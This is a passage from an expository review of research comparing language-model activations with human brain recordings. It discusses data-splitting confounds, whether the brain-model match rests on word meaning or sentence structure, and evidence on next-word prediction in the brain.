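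His main reply is that most groups don't make the mistake. In the papers he checked, Caucheteux and King used contiguous splits, as did all the work from Hasson's group that he took part in, and Huth's group usually tests its models on a story left out of training. He admits that he picked papers he already knew, but a more systematic count in the published version of the reanalysis supports him. Of 28 studies on other datasets, only one used shuffled splits. However, of the eight studies that the UCLA team identified as using shuffled splits, only one clearly reported it, so readers of the others would have had trouble noticing.

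Nastase also points out that many fMRI studies since 2016 have controlled for word rate. They typically include the number of words and speech sounds in the regression with the language model, so that they measure only what the model adds. His reply is less complete on position, which Hadidi and colleagues found few studies had controlled for. Huth's group was the first to raise the problem, in 2023. It noticed signals tied to position in the first 100 seconds of stories and removed those seconds from its test data. The problem may also affect other brain recordings of people listening to stories.

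Third, he argues that the datasets are unusual. They have only five or ten participants, and two of them use short written texts that may be too simple or dull for a language model's knowledge of context to help. Not finding an effect in such data is weak evidence that it is absent in people who listen to hours of engaging stories. Nastase notes that two larger studies, by Caucheteux and King and by Antonello and Huth, found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores that is missing here.

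Nastase suggests that the choice of brain areas may also matter. Researchers select the language network's voxels for responding more to sentences than to made-up words, so these voxels might respond strongly to every sentence, whatever it is about. An encoding model needs the response to vary from one sentence to another, so effects of meaning may be hard to find in these voxels, and effects of position and word rate unusually easy to find. The UCLA team replies that responses in these areas do vary reliably between sentences, but accepts that simple features might have an advantage there.

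The published paper makes more cautious claims than the preprint. The version that Nastase reviewed had "illusions of alignment" in its title, while the published title says only that spurious alignment "can emerge". The published text also states that the study isn't a blanket critique and that its conclusions apply to the three datasets. The team improved the methods too. In the preprint, they had standardized features over the whole dataset before splitting it, which lets a little information about the test data into the training data. In the published version, they standardized features using only the training data.

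### Checks on other data

Only a few studies have applied one method to many datasets. According to *LITcoder* (2025), which describes a software library for encoding models, most work on continuous speech or text reports results from a single dataset. Teams also tend to extract features, align them in time and split the data in different ways, so their scores are hard to compare.

In the conference abstract *How well do language models describe the brain?*, Fodor (2025) reanalysed six fMRI datasets, with 74 participants in total, in an attempt to apply a common method across them. Some participants read sentences or stories, and others listened to stories. To reduce the effect of autocorrelation, Fodor cut the stories into sentences and estimated a separate brain response to each one, as researchers do when sentences appear in isolation. He then compared the responses with language models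 and static embeddings, using encoding models and RSA.

Every model had a significant positive correlation with every dataset, and the two methods mostly agreed on which models did better. The match is therefore not limited to Pereira2018 or to regressions with thousands of weights. Language models usually beat static embeddings, but the advantage was modest and varied between datasets. The abstract doesn't report the size of the correlations, or whether sentences from the same story could be in both the training and test data. RSA has no training data, but the model and brain geometries will still match to some extent if neighbouring sentences have similar meanings and also get similar brain responses because they are close in time.

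*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used transformers trained on something other than language as a control. These would be expected to get good brain scores too if the scores came from the transformer architecture or the regression. Parra gave the 243 sentences of the smaller Pereira2018 experiment to three transformers trained to fill in gaps in protein sequences, which are chains of amino acids written as letters, and used their activations to predict the responses of six people. The protein models scored at most 0.03 of the noise ceiling, while the models trained on text scored from 0.23 to 0.65.

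The comparison with protein models makes it unlikely that just any large transformer would produce the match, but it is a weaker test of whether the match concerns language processing. A protein model's vocabulary consists mainly of letters for amino acids, so the model may hardly distinguish one English sentence from another. A text-trained model represents what a sentence is about, which is enough to link the sentence with its neighbours under shuffled splits. Parra divided the sentences into five parts for training and testing but doesn't specify whether he kept passages together. If he didn't keep them together, the text-trained models could have benefited from autocorrelation while the protein models could not.

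Parra also set to zero the part of the model that marks each token's position, and scores fell by up to 0.4. He interprets this as evidence that sentence structure matters for the match. But the models had learned to rely on this information throughout training, so removing it may make them represent everything about a sentence less well. Position markers also help a model encode sentence length, which by itself predicts brain responses in this dataset. The drop is therefore compatible with the explanation Hadidi and colleagues propose.

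### Two preprints with mostly negative results

The most negative results come from *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, a May 2026 preprint by Xiao Jia of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Jia used three public datasets that record brain activity at a finer time resolution than fMRI. In Brain Treebank, ten patients with electrodes in the brain watched films. In Podcast ECoG, nine patients listened to a podcast. In MEG-MASC, healthy people listened to stories during MEG, and Jia used data from 11 of them. The language models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

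Jia set four requirements for saying that a model aligns with the brain. The model's activations must predict brain responses better than a series of controls do. They must also match how responses vary across sensors or electrodes. Removing one kind of information from the activations, such as surprisal, must worsen the corresponding predictions more than others. Finally, the match between activations and brain recordings must come close enough to how well brain recordings match each other. A comparison passed only if it met every requirement and the result held across enough recordings.

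None of the 146 comparisons passed or even met the first requirement, so the outcome depends largely on the controls and on how well the predictions worked. Of the eight kinds of control, some replaced the activations with random numbers, with or without the same autocorrelation. Another shifted the real activations in time so that they no longer lined up with the words. Others scrambled the words or swapped the model's layers. The activations had to beat the best of these controls as well as simple features of the text.

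This requirement is strict. If the real activations and all eight controls were equally good, the real ones would score highest only about one time in nine. Even a model that is slightly better than every control will often lose to whichever control happened to do well on that recording. Some controls also retain a good deal of information about language. If two layers of a model predict brain responses equally well, the model fails the test, even though this shows only that both layers contain the relevant information. Jia acknowledges that the controls may absorb some real effects of language.

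Before any comparison with controls, only 35 of 414 predictions correlated positively with the brain data. If the activations were unrelated to the brain, the number should be closer to half, since a meaningless correlation is about as likely to be slightly positive as slightly negative. The low number may be partly bad luck, because the 414 results aren't independent and 378 of them come from MEG-MASC. But the analysis mostly failed to predict brain activity in the first place, so there was very little for the controls to explain.

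That could mean that these models contain nothing useful about the brain, or that the analysis wasn't sensitive enough to detect what they do contain. Jia ran several checks to exclude the second possibility. In one, made-up brain data and made-up activations shared an artificial signal, which passed all four requirements. But the regression predicted this signal with a score of 0.99, hundreds of times higher than typical scores for real language, so the check doesn't show that the method could detect a weak effect. Brain recordings in Brain Treebank also agreed well with each other, which shows that the recordings are stable but not that the analysis aligned them correctly with the text.

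The checks on simple responses to sound are more informative, since any recording of a listening brain should contain such responses. In Brain Treebank, the response to the start of words in the first tenth of a second passed only 5 of 30 tests. In Podcast ECoG, none of 180 tests of simple features such as the start of words passed, partly because there were too few usable stretches of data. Loudness did better than its controls in six of the eight podcast recordings that could be read, but with a typical correlation of only 0.0065. An analysis that barely detects loudness or the start of a word isn't likely to detect subtler effects of meaning.

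The podcast results also conflict with earlier work on such recordings. Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-2's embeddings predicted activity at many electrodes, but they averaged the signal over only 200 milliseconds at a time. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, a later preprint by Jia (2026), reports that the summaries of the podcast data cover the whole first second after a word begins. Because the podcast has nearly three words a second, each summary mixes the responses to several words.

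The later preprint, from June, uses the same three datasets with eight small models and reports more positive results. Of 432 comparisons, 67 beat their controls, 38 in Brain Treebank and 29 in Podcast ECoG. Of 11,232 raw scores, 5,541 (49%) were above zero, which is about what chance would produce, though Jia describes positive predictions as widespread. Averaged within participants, the mean correlations were 0.0058 for Brain Treebank, −0.0001 for MEG-MASC and 0.0033 for Podcast ECoG, and none differed reliably from zero. On average, the models also did worse than the best control in all three datasets. Some of the 67 successes may be real, but one would expect a number of successes even if no model had any advantage.

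The share of positive raw scores rose from 8% in the May preprint to 49% in the June preprint, and the number of comparisons that beat their controls rose from none to 67. The two preprints differ somewhat in their models and in how they count comparisons, but they use the same recordings, so the change suggests that the results depend heavily on details of the analysis. The preprints are a useful warning that a positive score alone is weak evidence. They don't show that the models lack a match with the brain, because the analysis would probably have missed a match even if there was one.

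### How much of the match remains

Little of the match on the three datasets used by Schrimpf and colleagues requires a language model. Under contiguous splits, GPT-2 XL still predicts brain responses, but simple features account for more than 80% of its success in every dataset, and it improves on them in fewer than 5% of voxels or electrodes. The claim that the best models capture nearly all of the explainable response to sentences therefore doesn't hold under these controls. GPT-2 XL did add something in Pereira2018, where it predicted responses significantly better than position, length and GloVe combined for two of the three ways of reducing a sentence's token activations to one list of numbers.

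Caucheteux and King's data are more favourable. They used contiguous splits, and their untrained networks had an average fMRI score of 0.019, compared with 0.048 for a middle layer of a trained network. If the untrained score mostly reflects position and length, as it does in the UCLA reanalysis, training adds about 0.029, or 60% of the trained score. This estimate is rough because a trained network may represent position and length more clearly than an untrained one.

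Two earlier experiments avoid some of these problems by design. Goldstein and colleagues swapped GPT-2's embeddings between occurrences of the same word and found that predictions got substantially worse. The swap left the timing of every word in the podcast unchanged, so word rate can't explain the difference. Tuckute and colleagues used isolated sentences that were all six words long, so sentence length and position in a passage can't explain the match they found. Their regression also predicted responses in people whose recordings weren't used to fit it, and slow changes in one person's scan can't help predict another's.

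## Whether the match rests on word meaning or on sentence structure

"The nurse thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the nurse" contain the same words but describe different events. To tell them apart, a reader has to combine the words according to their roles, which is a large part of understanding a sentence. The match that remains after controlling for timing, word rate and position might partly reflect this structure, or it might come almost entirely from the meanings of the separate words.

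One way to test how well word meanings alone can predict brain responses is to average the static embeddings of all the words in a sentence. The average doesn't depend on word order, so the two sentences about the nurse get identical lists of numbers, and any regression that uses these lists must predict the same brain response to both. This model has no grammar, but it could still predict a good deal of brain activity, because brain responses vary with topic and a sentence containing "nurse" and "doctor" is usually about medicine, whoever thanks whom. If language models get their brain scores in the same way, the scores are not evidence that they put sentences together as people do.

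Comparing contextual with static embeddings doesn't show whether the match rests on word meaning or on sentence structure. Contextual embeddings did better in the podcast study but not in the *Little Prince* study. Context also indicates both who did what and which sense of a word such as "shot" is meant. The information about word sense would improve the predictions even if the model's activations contained nothing about who did what.

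### Scrambled sentences

A more direct method is to alter the text and measure how much the score falls. A team at MIT did this in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024). They fitted the usual regression to GPT-2 XL's activations for the intact sentences of Pereira2018. They then gave GPT-2 XL altered versions of the held-out sentences and used those activations to predict people's brain responses to the originals. If an alteration removed something the regression relied on, the predictions would get worse.

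| What GPT-2 XL received in the test | Brain score |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 |
| The same words with one neighbouring pair swapped | 0.32 |
| The same words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Only the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs) | 0.28 |
| Only the nouns | 0.21 |
| Only the function words (such as "in" and "that") | 0.06 |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
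| A sentence from the same broad topic | 0.11 |
| A list of random words | 0.03 |

Reversing the sentence lowered the score more than any other scrambling, but only by about a quarter. Removing the content words lowered it by more than four fifths. The team concluded that the match depends mainly on the meaning of the content words, and much less on word order or function words.

However, the study used shuffled splits, so the regression could predict well just by using cues to which passage a sentence came from. Unlike "in" and "that", content words such as "beekeeper" and "pollen" identify the passage whatever order they appear in. We would therefore expect roughly the pattern in the table even if the regression had learned nothing about how the brain responds to meaning.

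Two of the results look especially doubtful for this reason. Replacing a sentence with another from the same passage kept most of the score, while replacing it with one from the same broad topic lost about two thirds of it. Sentences from the same passage are closer in meaning, but people had also read them within seconds of each other. The test set also often contained only one sentence from a passage, leaving nothing to swap it with, so about 54% of the sentences in the same-passage condition kept their own activations. The team repeated the test with larger test sets, which reduced this to 17%, and reports that the main pattern held.

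Lists of random words scored close to zero in the main analysis, but surprisingly well when the team also fitted the regression to random lists and gave GPT-2 XL the preceding lists as context. Lists in the same "passage" then shared much of their context, which was probably enough to link them. The team attributes the high score to an unwanted interaction between the context and the way they split the data.

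The study shows that the score on this dataset hardly depends on word order, but it can't tell us how much of the score comes from word meaning. Little of the score remains when the data are split into contiguous blocks for training and testing.

Ordinary sentences are also a poor test of structure, because their words usually make sense in only one arrangement. Given "beekeepers", "conserve" and "plants", a reader can tell that the beekeepers do the conserving. The MIT team acknowledges that a model given the scrambled words may be able to reconstruct the original sentence. They suggest that structure might matter more in sentences like "The boy introduced the teacher to the girl", where only the order shows who did what.

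### The same words in different roles

In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18. One group starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some sentences in the group add details such as a time or place, which changes the words but leaves the event much the same. Others replace the subject, verb or object. In others, the same nouns swap roles, so that the director brings the cameraman to the equipment. The researchers revised their analysis in May 2026 after peer review.

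Thirty people read the sentences in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which can produce more detailed images than the usual 3-tesla machines because its magnet is stronger. They saw each sentence four times, in an order randomized for each person so that sentences from the same group did not systematically appear close together. After adjusting for differences in sentence length, the team used RSA to compare the geometry of the brain responses with that of four kinds of model.

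The simplest model averages the static embeddings of a sentence's words. The second is a set of five transformers, whose correlations the team averaged. The third turns each sentence into a graph that links an action to its participants, and counts the links that two graphs share. The fourth sorts the words by role, such as the one who acts or the thing that moves, and makes a separate static embedding for each role. It then compares two sentences role by role, so it compares "director" with "cameraman" when each is the one who acts.

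Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with the language network. The correlations for the averaged embeddings and the transformers differed by only 0.001, and the role model was within 0.01 of the transformers. The graph model's correlation was about 0.04 higher. These small differences are unsurprising, because most pairs contain sentences from different groups with different vocabularies, so a model can represent them as dissimilar without encoding any grammar.

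The results were different for the 918 pairs within groups, whose sentences share many words. The table also shows each model's correlation with similarity ratings that the team collected online from other people.

| Model | Correlation with the language network (918 pairs) | Correlation with human ratings (918 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
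| Graph of meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Explicit roles | 0.070 | 0.698 |

A negative correlation means that sentence pairs the model rates as more similar tend to get less similar brain responses. Suppose the averaged embeddings give the original cameraman sentence a similarity of 0.85 to a version with a time and place added, and 1.00 to the swapped version. If the brain responses for those pairs have similarities of 0.30 and 0.20, the model has ranked the pairs in the wrong order. Many such reversals produce a negative correlation. The same model had a positive correlation over all pairs, so the negative result doesn't mean that word meaning is irrelevant to the brain. Fodor and colleagues designed the groups so that sentences with more words in common would often be less similar in meaning, and the size of the negative correlation (−0.204) depends on that design.

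The transformers did much better than the averaged embeddings, so their activations reflect some structure. But their activations for swapped sentences were still too similar, and their overall ranking of these pairs was slightly worse than chance. The team had predicted that the role model would come first, the transformers second and the averaged embeddings last. The role model outperformed the transformers consistently across participants, so its advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

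Even so, the role model's fit is very poor in absolute terms. Its correlation of 0.070 corresponds to about 0.5% of the variance in the rankings. Noise in each person's data explains some of this, and the correlations were generally stronger when the team averaged the brain data over participants first. The study is better evidence that the role model beats the transformers on these pairs than that the brain represents sentences as the role model does. The sentences are also artificial, since each has a single clause in the active voice, with no pronouns or names, and people rarely encounter 18 variations on one event.

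The human ratings are a more serious difficulty. If the brain data reflect what the sentences mean, people's judgements of how similar the sentences are should match the data well. The judgements were reliable, since the average ratings from two halves of the raters correlated at about 0.95 (after a standard correction for the smaller samples). Yet over the 918 sentence pairs, the judgements had a correlation close to zero with the brain data, lower than the role model's. Fodor and colleagues point out that the raters were not the people who were scanned and did a different task, comparing sentences side by side rather than reading them one at a time. These differences may explain some of the gap, but the role model may still fit the brain data partly for reasons other than meaning.

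The match could come from how the sentences look. The graph model matched the visual cortex, which mainly processes what is on the screen, better than any other area. When the team adjusted for similarity in the visual cortex, the four models ranked in the same order, and the transformers' correlations fell more than those of the models with explicit structure. One of the journal's reviewers still regards the overlap with vision as a weakness, because the structured models' correlations also fell in other areas.

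Representing sentence structure explicitly doesn't guarantee a good match with the brain. The same graphs matched poorly when the team used a different measure of similarity. A second role-based model, which identified the roles more crudely, also matched poorly. So did models of grammar alone, which represent how phrases fit together but not what the words mean.

Transformers may still represent who did what, despite these results. When the team asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences in each pair were, its answers correlated at 0.838 with the human ratings over the 918 pairs, higher than any other method. GPT-4 also assigned the roles used in the role-based model, which matched the brain best, so that match relied on a transformer's grasp of sentence structure. Information about roles may take up only a small part of an activation, and an encoding model could pick out that part but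 plain RSA can't. The finding is evidence against brains and transformers arranging sentences in a similar geometry, but both may still contain the same information about roles.

### Breaking the match into readable parts

Researchers can also find out what a match consists of by replacing the activations with features that people can interpret. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) did this in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list. A researcher can often work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. For example, one feature in this study responds to descriptions of places, and another to informal talk about emotions and relationships.

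Eight people heard 200 varied sentences three times each, in a mixed order, while 7-tesla fMRI recorded their brain responses. The language model was Google's Gemma 2, with about 2 billion parameters, and the list had about 32,000 features. For each voxel, an automatic procedure chose the features that best predicted its responses, and a ridge regression then combined them with the sentence's average surprisal. In the voxels that the team used to check the method, about 18 features per voxel predicted responses nearly as well as the model's full activations of 2,304 numbers.

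Within the language network, surprisal alone predicted responses relatively well in frontal areas, and adding the features did not significantly improve the predictions in the middle frontal gyrus. In temporal areas, the features clearly improved the predictions. The same contrast between frontal and temporal areas appeared in two other fMRI datasets, one of which used stories. The match therefore seems to reflect partly how hard a sentence is to process and partly what it is about.

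The features that the regressions selected most often support this. One responds to places and scenes. Another tracks how many tokens a sentence contains, and because all the sentences had the same number of words, a high count means the model split rare words into pieces. Other common features concern people, emotions, questions and consequences. The regressions also relied heavily on the 128 most general features, which make up 0.4% of the list. A voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so fMRI may favour general features even if individual neurons respond to more specific ones.

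The features that Lepori and colleagues describe include some for form, such as questions and possessive pronouns, but none for who did what to whom. This is only weak evidence that roles don't contribute to the match, because the team averaged each feature over all the tokens in a sentence. If the model had one feature for "doctor" and another for whoever acts, each would have the same average in both sentences about the nurse and the doctor. Only a feature for a doctor who acts would differ between them. Surprisal also depends partly on grammar, since a word that doesn't fit the sentence so far is unexpected, so the good results for surprisal in frontal areas could reflect difficulties with structure as well as rare words.

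The researchers conclude that the features organizing language in the model and the brain partly overlap, but they presume that the two systems arrive at those features by very different means.

Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, estimated how much of the match could be explained by word meanings. They used four language models to score each content word in a set of spoken stories on 65 properties, such as how strongly it relates to faces, paths, music or fear. The scores took into account about ten tokens of context. They then compared these scores with activations from a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, using fMRI data from seven people and testing on a story left out of training.

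On average across the brain, the activations explained 3.9% of the variance in the responses and the 65 properties explained 2.8%. Together they explained 3.9%, about the same as the activations alone. The 65 properties can therefore account for about 71% of what LLaMA2-7B predicts, based on the same kind of overlap calculation as in the UCLA reanalysis. No single property accounted for much of this overlap. Removing the most important one, which concerns numbers, reduced the overlap by only about 3%, while removing the top 20 together reduced it by 27%.

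Context can change a word's score, so these scores reflect slightly more than the meanings of separate words. But they contain no explicit information about how the words fit together, so most of LLaMA2-7B's success on these stories doesn't require such information. This agrees with the earlier finding that 35 questions about content can predict brain responses as well as activations do.

However, the 71% may reflect word rate as well as meaning. Kolling and Toneva added up the scores of the words within each fMRI image, so the totals also depend on how many content words the person heard in that time. The calculation compares only the properties and the activations, with no separate term for word rate.

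The remaining 29% is just as hard to interpret. It could partly reflect sentence structure, but LLaMA2-7B also received at least 256 preceding words of context, compared with about ten tokens for the property scores. The model may also represent aspects of meaning that the 65 properties leave out. Kolling and Toneva suggest matching the context lengths to find out how much of the difference comes from context. Researchers would still need a separate measure of sentence structure to show whether it contributes.

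### An experiment that would separate the readings

Structure is hard to isolate partly because grammatical sentences are also more predictable than scrambled ones. A model may match the brain better on intact sentences because both respond to the grammar, or because both respond to how expected the words are. Zhao and Brennan (2025) describe an experiment that separates the two in *Probing LLM-brain alignment when structure dissociates from statistics*. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to record 35 people reading three kinds of sentences. The sentences were normal, grammatical but nonsensical (such as the linguist Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"), or composed of made-up words with English endings (such as "Rupe sleen althes rore smountly"). The participants also read shuffled versions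 of all three.

Zhao and Brennan used GPT-2 XL's probabilities to match average surprisal across every kind of text except the normal sentences. A difference between the sentences of made-up words and their shuffled versions should then come from grammar, because neither has word meanings and both are equally unexpected to the model. The conference poster presents the design and some pilot checks, but no results on how well the model matches the brain. In the pilot, the activations of a smaller GPT-2 model contained information about whether a text was intact or shuffled, even when its words were made up.

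Zhao and Brennan reason that if the model and the brain represent grammar similarly, an encoding model should fit about equally well with or without grammar. But the fit could be equal because the regression relies on features both versions share, such as word length or position. The design also compares sentences that have a structure with strings that have none, whereas the nurse and doctor example requires a choice between two possible structures.

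A stricter test would combine swapped roles with an encoding model. The words "boy", "teacher" and "girl" can fill the three roles in "The boy introduced the teacher to the girl" in six plausible ways. Averaged word embeddings are identical for all six sentences. If researchers subtract the average brain response to the six from the response to each, they remove everything that depends only on which words are present. A model that ignores word order can't predict any of what is left. The researchers would fit the regression on some sets of words and test it on sets with different nouns and verbs, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing particular people in particular roles.

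Word order would still be a problem, because the person who acts always comes first in these sentences. The test sentences could therefore be passive, as in "The teacher was introduced to the girl by the boy", where the boy acts but comes last. A regression trained on active sentences would make the wrong predictions if it had learned to treat the first noun as the one who acts, but could still make the right ones if it relied on roles.

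The brain responses to the six sentences would also have to differ reliably, or a failure would show only that the recordings were too noisy. The small correlations in the study by Fodor and colleagues suggest that this would take many repetitions of each sentence. Their data don't provide this test. A reviewer asked them to analyse the swapped pairs separately, but they declined because the study was designed to compare different kinds of pairs and a single kind would leave too few pairs.

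If GPT-2 XL or a newer model passed the test, its match with the brain would include who did what to whom, and averaged word meanings could no longer explain the match. The model might still have computed the roles by steps that no reader uses. If it failed even though the brain responses differed reliably, then a regression could not match any information about roles in its activations to the brain's. That would make the case that the match rests on word meaning much stronger.

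## Whether the brain predicts the next word as a model does

Prediction is the most specific step that language models and brains are said to share. Almost any system that understands language will represent what words mean, but it needn't predict the next word. Most language models learn by making such predictions. According to a prominent theory called predictive coding, the brain learns in much the same way, by predicting what it will perceive next and using its errors to improve. If the theory is right about language, brains and models share part of a learning procedure as well as representations of what words mean.

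Even if the brain uses predictive coding, it would differ from GPT-2 in when it checks its predictions. GPT-2 compares its probabilities with the actual next token only during training. When the trained model reads a text, it takes in each new token as input and computes no error unless a researcher adds that calculation. In predictive coding, the brain keeps comparing its predictions with its input.

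Researchers also mean different things by prediction in the brain. Some mean pre-activation, in which the brain starts to represent features of "keys" before anyone says "keys". Others mean only that context makes an expected word easier to process once it arrives. Plenty of evidence supports this weaker claim. People read expected words faster, and their brains respond less strongly to them. The dispute is mostly about pre-activation.

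Researchers often cite three findings from encoding models as evidence that the brain predicts the next word. Models that predict words better have higher brain scores, a word's embedding predicts brain activity before the word begins, and adding the embeddings of later words improves an encoding model. Each finding is open to a different objection.

### Better predictors and higher brain scores

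Schrimpf and colleagues, who reported the first of these findings, used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted the next word. Perplexity is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Among their 43 models, those with lower perplexity tended to have higher brain scores.

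Under contiguous splits of the same recordings, the correlation between models' skill at predicting the next word and their brain scores depends on two static embedding models. Hadidi and colleagues retested 36 of the models, using the original measurements of prediction skill. The correlation was significant in every dataset with all 36 models, but in none without the two static embedding models. Static embeddings predict the next word poorly and also have low brain scores, so two such outliers can produce a correlation even if the other 34 models show no trend. Even under shuffled splits, the correlation among those 34 models was significant in only 6 of 12 comparisons.

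Hadidi and colleagues don't extend this result to other data. They note that studies with more data and longer stories often do find the correlation, as Antonello and Huth did across 97 representations. Other results are mixed, though. One study found the correlation among models of the same type but not across types, and in Caucheteux and King's experiment, brain scores fell somewhat for the models that predicted best. The correlation is probably real in larger datasets, at least over part of the range of prediction performance.

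But even a firm correlation would not show that brains predict words. The brain recordings are the same for every model, so the correlation only compares the models with each other. Features that help with many language tasks could produce it, as the German translation example showed.

Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, tested the connection between predicting brain activity and predicting the next word by comparing which words matter for each. They used fMRI data from eight people who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter*, and five language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. For each fMRI image, they estimated how much every word in the preceding text contributed to the prediction of brain activity and to the model's prediction of the next word. Their main method gradually changes the input from a blank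 to the real text and adds up the effect of each word along the way.

For each task, they then took the smallest set of words that accounted for a given share of the total contribution. They calculated the overlap between the two sets by dividing the number of words in both by the number in either. If each set has ten words and they share three, the overlap is 3/17, or about 0.18. For the words that made up the top 10% of the contributions, the overlap was between 0.1 and 0.2, which was more than chance, but most of the important words were different. Next-word prediction depended more on grammatical cues and on words at the very start and end of the text, while the brain predictions depended more on meaning and on elements of the story such as characters and actions. The results were similar for a second dataset, in which people listened to stories.

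This makes it unlikely that a brain score simply measures the information a model uses to guess the next word, but it is weaker evidence about what the brain does. The encoding model predicted a blurred fMRI response to many words, while the language model predicted only one word. Different words would probably matter for such different targets, even in a reader who predicts constantly. Proietti and colleagues got similar results when they used less of the preceding text for each fMRI image, but a single image still combines several words.

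### Brain activity before a word begins

In the podcast study, Goldstein and colleagues looked for prediction in the brain itself. They first tested whether people could predict the podcast's words when asked. Fifty people guessed each word of the transcript from the ten before it. On average, 28% of their guesses were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The words people predicted well were mostly those GPT-2 also predicted well (a correlation of 0.79). But people who can predict words when asked may not do so when they are just listening, so the researchers then studied the nine patients who had heard the podcast without being asked to predict anything.

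Regressions on GloVe embeddings predicted the patients' brain activity better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before a word began, while they were still hearing an earlier word. GPT-2's contextual embeddings predicted it up to 4 seconds ahead, but that is less surprising because these embeddings also contain information about the earlier words.

Neighbouring words in a text are correlated, so the embedding of "Holmes" might predict brain activity only because the listener has just heard "Sherlock". Goldstein and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways. They replaced GloVe with random lists of numbers, one for each distinct word, so that related words no longer had related embeddings. They removed pairs of words that occurred more than once. They also found that adding the upcoming word's list to a regression that already had the previous word's list improved the predictions.

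In one test, Goldstein and colleagues used words that GPT-2 had predicted incorrectly. Before such a word began, the embedding of the wrong word GPT-2 had chosen predicted the listener's brain activity well. After it began, brain activity matched the word actually spoken. They concluded that the activity before a word reflects what the listener expects, whether or not the expectation is correct.

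### What a recording of the sound can do

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, ran the same analysis on something that can't predict anything. The brain's response can correlate with the next word before that word begins, even if the brain predicts nothing. Suppose a feature of the word a person is hearing has a correlation of 0.20 with the brain's response and 0.30 with the same feature of the next word. If the rest of the response has nothing to do with the next word, the next word's feature will still have a correlation of 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 with the response. With enough data, a correlation of that size is easy to detect.

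The researchers first repeated the original result with MEG recordings from three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Word embeddings again predicted brain activity before the word began, and did so better for words that GPT-2 XL had guessed correctly. The researchers then replaced the brain data with the sound's energy in eight frequency bands and its overall loudness. A word's embedding predicted the sound that came before the word, again more accurately for predictable words. A sound recording can't anticipate anything, so both effects must come from regularities in the speech. The sound of the original podcast gave the same results.

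The sound recordings also passed the checks meant to rule out this explanation. Removing repeated pairs of words made no difference. Schönmann and colleagues then subtracted from each word's embedding whatever a linear regression could predict from the previous word's embedding. The adjusted embeddings no longer predicted earlier embeddings, but they still predicted earlier sounds, because the adjusted embedding for "Holmes" still differs from those for other words. A regression can therefore learn from the training data what sound or brain activity usually comes before "Holmes".

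A similar objection applies to the wrongly guessed words, though Schönmann and colleagues didn't test them. GPT-2 computes its guess from the words the listener has just heard, so the guess contains information about those words. If the podcast contains "Sherlock nodded" and GPT-2 guesses "Holmes", the embedding of "Holmes" is a better clue to "Sherlock" than the embedding of "nodded" is. So we would expect GPT-2's wrong guess to predict the earlier brain activity even in a listener who guessed nothing.

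In a second MEG dataset, 27 people heard computer-generated speech. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the brain data and the sound, which fits the idea that the effect in the brain follows the effect in the speech. But each person provided less than a tenth as much data, so a real effect in the brain might have gone undetected.

One reviewer asked whether picking up regularities is the same thing as prediction. Schönmann and colleagues answered that a system can contain these regularities passively, as a sound recording does, without generating any expectation. Another reviewer objected that the regularities might explain only part of the early brain activity, with real prediction explaining the rest. The researchers accept that they haven't ruled this out. They propose that early brain activity should count as evidence for prediction only if the embeddings predict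 it better than they predict a passive system such as the sound. Their own MEG data didn't meet this standard. But brain recordings contain much more noise than a description of the sound does, so even a brain that predicts constantly could fail to meet it.

In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary published alongside the study, Antonello (2026) calls the passive explanation a "mirage". He had earlier proposed the feature-discovery account with Huth, so he was already sceptical of this kind of evidence. He thinks the new study shows that the original method can't establish that the brain predicts the next word, and he asks for experiments that test causes instead of correlations.

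### Whether the brain uses the same code before and after

If the brain pre-activates "keys", its activity just before the word might resemble its activity just after. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tested this with the Sherlock Holmes and podcast recordings. They trained a regression on brain activity about 300 milliseconds after words began, when embeddings predicted that activity best, and applied the regression to earlier activity. It worked only in a narrow period right before the word. The team estimates that this resemblance could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the early effect.

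Azizpour and colleagues also removed from the early activity whatever they could predict from the later activity. The small overlap disappeared, but new regressions fitted to the remaining early activity worked nearly as well as before. The researchers conclude that the early effect is not pre-activation.

The journal eLife published the paper with its reviews, and the journal's editors rated the evidence "incomplete". The main objection is that the brain's prediction of a word need not have the same form as its response to that word. The brain might represent "probably some small object" before the word and "keys" after it, and a regression trained on one would fail on the other. Azizpour and colleagues accept that this test rules out only an early copy of the later response. They also found that the link between embeddings and brain activity kept changing after the word began, so a regression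 trained at one moment soon stopped working even while the person was still processing the word. The regression's failure before the word is therefore weaker evidence against prediction than it seems.

Three other objections concern details of the study, and the team has promised to address them in a revision. The team left out words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, and these words are often longer and more meaningful. It gave GPT-2 only 50 tokens of context, and most of its graphs lack significance tests.

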